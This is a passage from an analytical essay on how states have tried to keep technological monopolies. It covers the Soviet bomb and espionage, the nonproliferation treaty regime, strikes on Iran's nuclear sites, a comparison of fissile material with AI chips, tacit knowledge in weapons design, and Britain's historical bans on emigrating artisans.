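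The attempt to control uranium made the Soviet project harder to see, because officials who believed they had cut off the supply discounted evidence that the Soviets had found another one.

### Spies, a published report and the proof at Hiroshima

Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the British and American projects, by a Soviet participant's estimate that Ord cites. In 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of Britain's secret report on the feasibility of a bomb. In 1943 Soviet scientists learned from espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. They had thought that a reactor required enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of fuel and moderator, the material that slows neutrons. They then quickly worked out that spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator was better.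 In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it.

Estimates of how much time this saved vary:

- Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because the Soviets would otherwise have learned about plutonium in August 1945 instead of March 1943.
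- The US Congress's atomic energy committee concluded in 1951 that the spies had saved at least eighteen months.
- The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years.
- Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the saving may have been small, because the Soviets had to wait for uranium and plutonium whatever they knew about design.

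Wellerstein's point is strong for the final years, because the reactor that produced the plutonium for the first test started up only in June 1948, and a finished design would have been useless before then. It is weaker for the early years, when spies told Soviet scientists which kind of reactor to build. But in 1943 the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists and a couple of tonnes of uranium, so it could not make full use of its two-year head start on plutonium. In 1951 the Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that copying the American bomb saved them at most about two years of design work.

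The American government published some of the same information itself. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The report described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Groves had commissioned it because thousands of scientists were about to return to universities, and he wanted them to know what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. He told the senators that the report contained only science that people already knew or could easily deduce.

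The Smyth Report mostly confirmed what spies had already told the Soviets, but they did learn from its censorship. The first release had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The authorities removed the sentence from the next version, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed. Secrecy had also alerted Soviet physicists to the American work during the war, when they saw that prominent American colleagues had stopped publishing on fission.

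Above all, the Americans could not hide that a bomb worked. Before August 1945, a government risked spending a fortune on a project that might fail. If it valued a bomb at $4 billion but gave the project a one-in-four chance of success, it should have spent no more than $1 billion. After Hiroshima, it could be nearly certain of success and should have been willing to spend almost the full $4 billion. Stalin reacted in much this way. Within weeks of Hiroshima, he put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of his secret police, in charge of the Soviet project and gave it first claim on people and materials. Some of its scientists worked in closed cities and prison laboratories. The Soviets tested a bomb four years later. The Americans had needed a little under three years from the start of their own all-out effort.

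### An international monopoly

Some American officials wanted to hand the monopoly to an international body before it ended. In a declaration of 15 November 1945, reproduced by the Truman Library (1945), the American, British and Canadian leaders promised to share basic science for peaceful uses, but they wanted enforceable safeguards before they disclosed industrial details. Safeguards were difficult because, as Groves explained to the senators, the same material could fuel a power plant or a bomb. Inspectors would need access to every laboratory and factory in the world, and he doubted that countries would allow it.

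*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a State Department committee and its expert consultants, including Oppenheimer, produced in March 1946, offered a way round this. An international authority would own or control all uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material, and countries would get only safer materials for research and power. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have plants to respond with.

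The plan meant giving up American secrets, but its drafters believed that "our present monopoly will inevitably disappear" and that sharing would only make this happen sooner.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed to negotiate, presented a revised American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

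Each side had good reason to fear the other's timetable. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to surveys and give up their bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the process then stalled, only the United States would have the bomb and the experience of making it. The Soviets also expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in the new authority, and they did not want foreigners running part of their industry or inspecting their closed society. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building their own. A violator with a veto could also have blocked its own punishment. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm against it.

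On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Baruch's position on the veto made agreement harder, and so did the American bomb tests in the Pacific that July. A softer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had started his crash project ten months before Baruch spoke, and there is little sign that he would have stopped it for any arrangement that left the Americans with their experience of building bombs.

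### The case for preventive war

The remaining way to keep the monopoly was to destroy the Soviet project by force, or threaten to. Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that a realistic United States would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them if it tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the implosion bomb, favoured striking first. He argued that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would sooner or later mean war, and that the war would be much worse if both sides had bombs.

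One weakness in this argument is that it assumes war was inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union fought no nuclear war during the Cold War, although that doesn't show that the risk was low.

The military case was also weak. The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and 170 in mid-1949, and in early 1948 it had only about thirty aircraft able to drop them. American intelligence did not know where all the Soviet plants were. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could have advanced into Western Europe in response. To keep the monopoly afterwards, the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or bomb it again whenever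 it rebuilt.

Politics ruled out preventive war even for people who accepted the strategic argument for it. Groves told the senators that enforcing inspection would require a readiness to attack "on the drop of a hat". He did not believe Americans would ever start a war because a foreign government had kept an inspector out of a city, perhaps blaming bad roads or smallpox. Forecasts of a long monopoly also made action seem less urgent. Some of the loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet test. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he said he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants if ordered. Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September.

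### Control of inputs, detection and cost

The second premise of the argument for a lasting monopoly is that the holder can control an input with no substitute. Uranium had no practical substitute in 1945. The premise held inside the United States, where the government owned all fissionable material and no private American group built a bomb. Abroad, Groves controlled only the cheap ore. He could raise a rival's costs, but the Soviet government was willing to pay them. Controlling an input stops such a government only if it cannot get the input elsewhere at any price.

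The record is worse on the third premise, detection and enforcement. American analysts were wrong by almost four years about the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. They got firm proof only after the explosion, when an American aircraft collected radioactive debris over the Pacific in September 1949. Earlier warning would have helped only if the government had been prepared to act on it. Groves believed the United States could stay ahead of every other nation for all time, but he told the senators that being a few steps ahead would do no good if a rival had enough bombs.

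The fourth premise is that the holder will keep accepting the sacrifices needed to maintain its monopoly. The United States spent money on ore and secrecy and accepted a quarrel with Britain, but it would not go to war, the only measure that might have worked. Once the Soviets had the bomb, withholding information from allies also achieved much less. In October 1951 Congress passed Public Law 235, which allowed the Commission to share some restricted data with other countries, though not weapon designs. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the two governments resumed close cooperation on weapons the next year. By then the United States had more to gain from keeping the bomb from countries that had not yet built one, an aim the Soviet Union came to share in the later treaty system.

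## Nuclear nonproliferation as a monopoly shared by several states

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested one. By the end of 1964, Britain, France and China had tested them too. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets those five states keep their weapons and forbids its other members to acquire any. This shared monopoly has been in force since 1970, though several other states have built nuclear weapons despite the treaty.

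### How the regime works

The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. As Gibbons (2021) explains, these states must not help weapons spread "in any way", and all other members promise never to seek them. In return, the other members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

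The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects treaty members without nuclear weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the declaration. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock, should come to zero. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved material between visits. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the approximate amount needed for one bomb.

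This method has limits at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent, inspectors cannot be sure about 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors also cannot use accounting to find material that a state never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret programme. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

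Other measures supplement the treaty. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on what they will sell and on what terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to play sellers off against each other. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder. The United States also promises to defend allies such as Japan and South Korea so that they don't need nuclear weapons of their own.

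| Measure | Effect on the means | Effect on the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier controls | Withhold equipment and materials | Little |
| Inspection | Makes it risky to divert material | Reassures neighbours |
| Peaceful nuclear aid | Adds to them | Rewards restraint |
| Security guarantees | None | Reduce the need for a bomb |
| Sanctions | Restrict money and imports | Make a programme costlier |
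| Attack | Destroys plants | May increase it |

Strictly speaking, only the measures that restrict the means of building a weapon are technology denial. The others are meant to make denial unnecessary. Sanctions do some of both, and the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that people underrate them. They seldom stop a programme that is already running, but the threat of sanctions deters states from starting one if they depend on American trade or protection. The states that go ahead anyway mostly have little to lose, so sanctions look ineffective in the cases where they are imposed.

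### The record in numbers

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. More than 30 states have explored building them, and ten have done so. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Libya are among those that gave up without building any. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

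Five states have built weapons since 1964:

| State | First weapon or test | Relation to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Late 1960s (never officially confirmed) | Never joined |
| India | Test in 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Around 1980 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons |
| Pakistan | Mid-1980s, tests in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | Test in 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

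North Korea is the only one of the five that had already joined the treaty when it started building weapons. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the system worked in that case because inspectors exposed the violations and gave other governments grounds to act. That is a fair assessment of the inspections, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

Between 1970 and 2006, four states built their first nuclear explosive, about one every nine years. No other state has done so since. At that earlier rate, the chance of a twenty-year gap would be about one in ten. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the gap suggests that the spread of nuclear weapons has slowed.

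Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of what the nonproliferation regime achieved, because it mostly counted countries that could build a bomb, many of which may never have wanted one.

### Did the superpowers collude?

There are two older explanations of the treaty. One treats it as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up weapons willingly in exchange for aid and for the same promise from their neighbours. The other treats it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two in a game-theoretic model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

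1. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its own clients have nuclear weapons.
2. France and China then got the bomb and became much more difficult allies. Both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were a threat to their control.
3. Most other states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one with many, provided that their rivals also abstain. They will comply voluntarily.
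4. A few states want the bomb anyway, and somebody has to coerce them.
5. Neither superpower will do this alone. Besides the expense, a superpower that punishes its client may drive the client into the arms of the other. Each therefore needs to know that the other will not offer help or protection.
6. Once other states expect joint enforcement, they have less reason to fear that a rival will get ahead of them, which makes voluntary compliance safer.

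A simple example shows why the theory needs both the bargain and the cartel. Suppose the regime is worth 40 to each superpower, and forcing one state to comply costs 10. With five holdouts the total cost is 50, so a superpower acting alone would lose 10, but two that split the cost would each gain 15. With twenty holdouts, each superpower's share would be 100 even after splitting the cost, so neither would enforce the regime.

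The United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons both to reduce the danger of nuclear war and to protect its position as an established power. Vandenbroeck recounts that in the 1960s a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, advised President Johnson to stop the spread to "any state, friend or foe". A 1992 American planning document, quoted in American Affairs, warned that nuclear weapons could start Germany and Japan "down the road to global competition".

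There is good evidence that the superpowers sometimes worked together. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressured South Africa, which abandoned the site but went on to build nuclear weapons in secret.

Historians object that the theory makes proliferation too central. Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), thinks the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other, and because the Soviets feared a nuclear West Germany far more than they feared China. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it, because West Germany had already signed the treaty and India was a useful counterweight to China.

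The United States made similar exceptions. It failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, then asked them not to test or declare the weapons. After the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, the American defense secretary, Harold Brown, said of Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". So the two superpowers enforced the monopoly jointly when it suited both, and each was willing to let a useful partner acquire nuclear weapons.

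### Whether restraint was voluntary

The rival account is that there was little to enforce, because many states either had no enemy that called for a nuclear weapon or had an ally to protect them. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the regime "a voluntary act of concerted national self-restriction" by countries that feel safe under American power.

It is difficult to test this against the collusion theory because both predict few nuclear states. They differ on some other points:

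- If joint enforcement did the work, countries that wanted a bomb should have stopped when both superpowers opposed them, and succeeded when one looked away. If lack of interest did it, most should have stopped without any threat.
- If guarantees did the work, interest should rise when an ally's protection looks doubtful, whatever the state of relations between the superpowers.
- If enforcement matters, restraint should weaken when the great powers stop cooperating. Countries with no interest would not change course.

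South Korea's history supports parts of both accounts. It began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw some of its troops, and gave it up when Washington threatened the alliance. South Korea wanted a bomb more as American protection weakened, but it still needed that protection, so the threat worked. A security guarantee is therefore also a means of coercion. In the same forum, the historian Hal Brands adds that nobody knows how much of a guarantee's effect comes from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed in the country. Sweden and Switzerland fit the voluntary account better, since neither had a formal ally that could threaten to leave.

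Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for their predictions. The data are evidence that the superpowers colluded, but they cannot show how many states would have built weapons if the superpowers had not. The theory is probably right about a few determined states and less important for most others.

A better test of how much security guarantees and enforcement matter may be under way. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation behind the nonproliferation regime. In *The End of Inhibition*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective. *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* summarizes research by Do Young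 Lee showing that South Koreans have lost confidence in American protection. If South Korea builds a bomb while Sweden and Switzerland do nothing, guarantees and enforcement will look more important than they do now.

### Centrifuges and the Khan network

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, made this easier to do and to hide. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller than the wartime American enrichment plants and uses far less electricity.

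A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm involved in centrifuge development. He took designs and the names of suppliers home, and Pakistan used them for its own programme. He later ran a network that sold the technology abroad. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Western governments broke up the network in 2003 and 2004.

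Kemp (2014) reviewed the history of centrifuges in twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, and his findings suggest that tighter security at one Dutch firm might not have prevented all this. Fourteen of the countries had acquired centrifuges with modest technical resources, which many developing countries could now match. He found that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. "The technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static", he wrote, while countries' own abilities have grown, as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He wants policy to concentrate on why states want the bomb.

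This is a serious problem for any lasting monopoly, because followers keep improving while the task stays equally hard. But a country that can make a centrifuge still has to build a plant that reliably produces enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Libya bought equipment from Khan's network but never got such a plant running. Supply controls can also force a buyer to go through middlemen, which takes time and gives intelligence services a chance to detect the purchases. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, called Kemp's case worth debating but doubted that one article would settle a dispute that has run since 1945.

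Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, points out that the civilian uses of nuclear technology can help the regime, because a government caught seeking a bomb can back down more easily if it can tell its public that it never wanted one. These uses are usually seen as a weakness, since a weapons programme can pass for a power programme.

### Enforcement by attack

In June 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 war. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid made Iraq more determined to get a bomb. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, cites her work and warns that measures against nuclear programmes can backfire in this way.

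Israel's 2007 attack on Syria was more successful than the attack on Iraq. It destroyed a reactor that Syria had built secretly with North Korean help, and Syria did not rebuild it. Syria relied on one building and foreign expertise, while Iraq had thousands of trained people and plenty of money.

An attacker also has to choose when to strike. In a model by Bas and Coe, one state watches another's programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Suppose the watcher loses 30 if it attacks and 100 if a bomb takes it by surprise, and half of all programmes never get close to a bomb. If it would spot a nearly finished bomb 80 percent of the time, its average loss from waiting is 22, so it waits. If it would spot one only half the time, that loss rises to 32.5, so it attacks at once. Good inspection can therefore prevent wars, and losing inspectors makes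 an attack more tempting. The model also allows for wars against programmes that were not close to success.

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In its last estimate before the attacks, the IAEA put Iran's stock at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

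The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed the deadline. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said talks were still possible if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz remained closed and an American naval blockade continued. An Iranian commander said shipping through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95 percent.

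By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never opened to inspectors, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported. In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's envoy says that blaming Iran for this confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

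The attacks have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, at least at the sites its enemies knew about. They have also left the outside world knowing much less about what Iran still has. It is unclear whether they have made Iran more determined to build a bomb. In September a lawmaker proposed leaving the treaty. A member of parliament's security committee replied that Iran would stay, on instructions from above, and should leave only once it had a bomb, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026).

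The treaty is under strain. Its members meet every few years to review it, and their conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, as in 2015 and 2022. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames deadlock over Iran. The head of the Russian delegation pointed to Israel and the United States in an interview with Chernenko (2026) of the newspaper Kommersant. But the treaty stays in force without these agreements, and North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal.

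### Fissile material and AI chips

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the IAEA to inspect it. The analogy is attractive because both technologies need scarce physical inputs. Few states can make fissile material, and few companies can make advanced AI chips. An authority that tracked the chips could limit who trained the most capable models. The proposed treaty against superintelligence relies partly on this idea.

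| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gives off radiation, but shielding can hide it | No telltale radiation; large data centers need visible power and cooling, small ones do not |
| Other uses | Few for weapons-grade material | Science, medicine, business and entertainment |
| Copying | Impossible | Very hard for chips, easy for a trained model |
| Pace | The amount needed for a bomb changes little | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
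| Suppliers | Uranium in many countries | Few companies, above all TSMC |
| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years before better chips replace them |

Advanced chips are easier to control than nuclear material in two respects. Groves could never buy up the world's uranium, but a government with influence over a handful of companies can restrict most of the supply of advanced chips. A country that loses access to new chips also falls behind as its old ones age, whereas a country with plutonium can keep it indefinitely.

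Copying is a much bigger problem in controlling AI than in controlling nuclear material. Nuclear accounting can reveal a theft because the stolen material is missing from the stock. But copying a model's weights leaves the original and the chips in place, so an inspector who counted only chips would not detect it.

Progress also undermines any fixed limit. Kemp worried about countries catching up with a technology that stood still, whereas a given AI ability becomes easier to achieve over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for that ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years. An authority would have to keep lowering its limit, and would eventually be inspecting ordinary businesses and universities. The best models would still need large data centers, so controls might preserve the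 leaders' advantage for longer than they could prevent others from gaining any particular ability.

The political bargain would be harder too. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep nuclear power. Advanced AI could bring wealth and scientific progress as well as military strength, so a country that gave it up would want a reliable share of the benefits. Many more countries would hold out without that share, and on the collusion theory enforcement becomes impractical when too many do. The United States and China would also have to agree that they feared the spread of AI more than they valued arming their allies with it. The nuclear superpowers reached the same view about nuclear weapons only after France and China had the bomb.

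## Confining the people who hold the knowledge

A state that controls materials and machines can still lose its monopoly on a technology when the people who understand it leave. To prevent this, rulers have banned skilled workers from emigrating, locked them up or sworn them to secrecy. China now limits foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers. In the best-documented cases, these measures delayed the spread of a technology but did not stop it.

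### Why skilled people are a chokepoint

Tacit knowledge makes people hard to replace. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, 2013). In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere often failed unless one of Lawrence's students helped them. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington. Anyone who could have kept Lawrence's students from working elsewhere would have controlled expertise that few others could supply.

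In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the same is true of the atomic bomb. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of the countries that had built bombs. A later version of the study appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

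Their first evidence is that the designers of the first atomic bomb badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making detonators fire at almost exactly the same moment.

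The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also said that written knowledge was still not enough decades later. Even the best computer models only approximated a nuclear explosion, so designers relied on judgment they had acquired by working with senior colleagues and watching tests. Dennis reports that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War.

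Countries that tried to copy a bomb had trouble too. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, who wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make crucibles that could hold molten plutonium. The British also never found a way to stop their explosive charges from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Their first plan, in 1944, was for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

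Pakistan's experience suggests that a country can have bomb material and still lack the skill to make a bomb from it. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. The Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official as saying that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

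### Whether the skill can be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this idea and treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

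Something like this has happened on a small scale. American factories stopped making a classified warhead material known as Fogbank around 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it were gone, and new batches failed. Engineers eventually found that the material had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients that nobody had known was important. A determined government with records and money recovered the lost skill within several years.

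There are several objections to the larger claim, some of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves:

- Every foreign programme they studied seems to have succeeded in its first test, and the Soviet, French and Chinese teams did so without much personal contact with earlier designers.
- The time a country took to build a bomb is a poor measure of how hard the design was, because it includes the time spent producing plutonium or enriched uranium.
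- People can learn relevant skills elsewhere, for example in nuclear power plants or by making armour-piercing explosives.
- The designers they interviewed may have exaggerated the need for experience because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests. However, the minority who favoured a ban also thought that experience mattered.
- Nobody knows whether a small group could skip most of the work and make a crude bomb.

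Manufacturers can also build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once required an especially skilled technician but that laboratories now buy a machine to do. Equipment did not remove the need for skilled people in Iraq's bomb programme. Before 1991, Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and obtained weapons-related software, but it still had no finished design, mainly because it lacked skilled people. The loss of the Osirak reactor had also forced it to take the harder uranium route.

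Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but that it causes more early failures, higher costs and delay, which gives other governments time to react.

Confining people achieves even that much only if the state keeps almost all of them. Suppose a country has 50 leading designers, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaving for a rival in any year. The chance that all 50 stay for ten years is less than 1 percent. If confinement cuts each designer's yearly chance of leaving to 0.1 percent, the chance that all 50 stay rises to about 61 percent. But a single defector brings only part of the necessary skill, as Britain's twenty veterans found.

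### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

Around 1718 John Law, who was running France's finances, recruited British craftsmen to work there. Parliament responded with an Act against luring artisans abroad. A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. Artisans who stayed abroad for six months after an official warning lost the right to inherit or own land in Britain. Early on, diplomats' warnings brought many of Law's recruits home.

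Foreign governments kept trying to recruit workers from England. John Holker, an English Catholic who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent several decades collecting industrial information for the French government and persuading English workmen to move to France, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. In 1749 Parliament raised the penalty for recruiters to £500 and a year in prison for each worker they recruited.

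Parliament also restricted machinery exports. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists statutes from 1695 onward that cover one textile trade after another. The 1781 Act extended the ban to models and plans of textile machines, punishable by a £200 fine and a year in prison. Acts of 1785 and 1786 added the metal trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. In 1799 Parliament made it an offence to entice coal miners abroad.

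Samuel Slater evaded these restrictions in 1789. He had served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire with Jedediah Strutt, whose former partner, Richard Arkwright, had built the first successful water-powered cotton mills. At 21, Slater sailed for New York without revealing his trade or carrying any drawings that officials could find. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, owned spinning machines based on British designs, but nobody could make them work well. Slater knew how such machines worked and rebuilt them with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power.

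Slater was far from the only source of British machine designs. The historian Garmon recounts that Henry Wansey, a Wiltshire cloth manufacturer, visited an American factory in 1794 and found improved versions of Arkwright's machines, which workers had built on the spot from English and Scottish models. By the end of 1809, the United States had 62 cotton mills operating.

Customs officers had little chance of stopping this traffic, because a mechanic looked much like any other emigrant and could lie about his trade. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that American officials had asked whether he took a false oath to get out. He answered with a line from a satirical poem, which said in effect that an oath binds the person who demands it, and they laughed and wrote it down. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major British ports and could buy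 insurance, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*.

It is hard to say how much the laws slowed the spread of British technology. Slater's machines came about nineteen years after Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford in 1771. The ban explains only part of that gap, because Britain and America were at war for eight of those years and Americans could buy cheap British cloth during the rest. The laws probably made it harder to obtain machines and recruit whole teams of workers, but they did not keep any major industrial rival from acquiring the technology.

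The restrictions also hurt British industry. Many industrialists opposed them because they cut off foreign customers and gave countries that could not buy British machines more reason to develop their own, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Some emigrants kept close ties to home. English lacemakers who moved to France avoided French tariffs but still bought machines and yarn, and hired workers, in the English East Midlands.

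Parliament repealed the ban on emigrating artisans in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery, with licences for some exports. A mechanic could therefore legally go to France and build a machine that his former employer was forbidden to ship there. Engineering firms wanted to export, while many Manchester cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors. Jeremy, using Board of Trade records, found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Parliament repealed the machinery ban in 1843.

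### Soviet prison laboratories and closed cities

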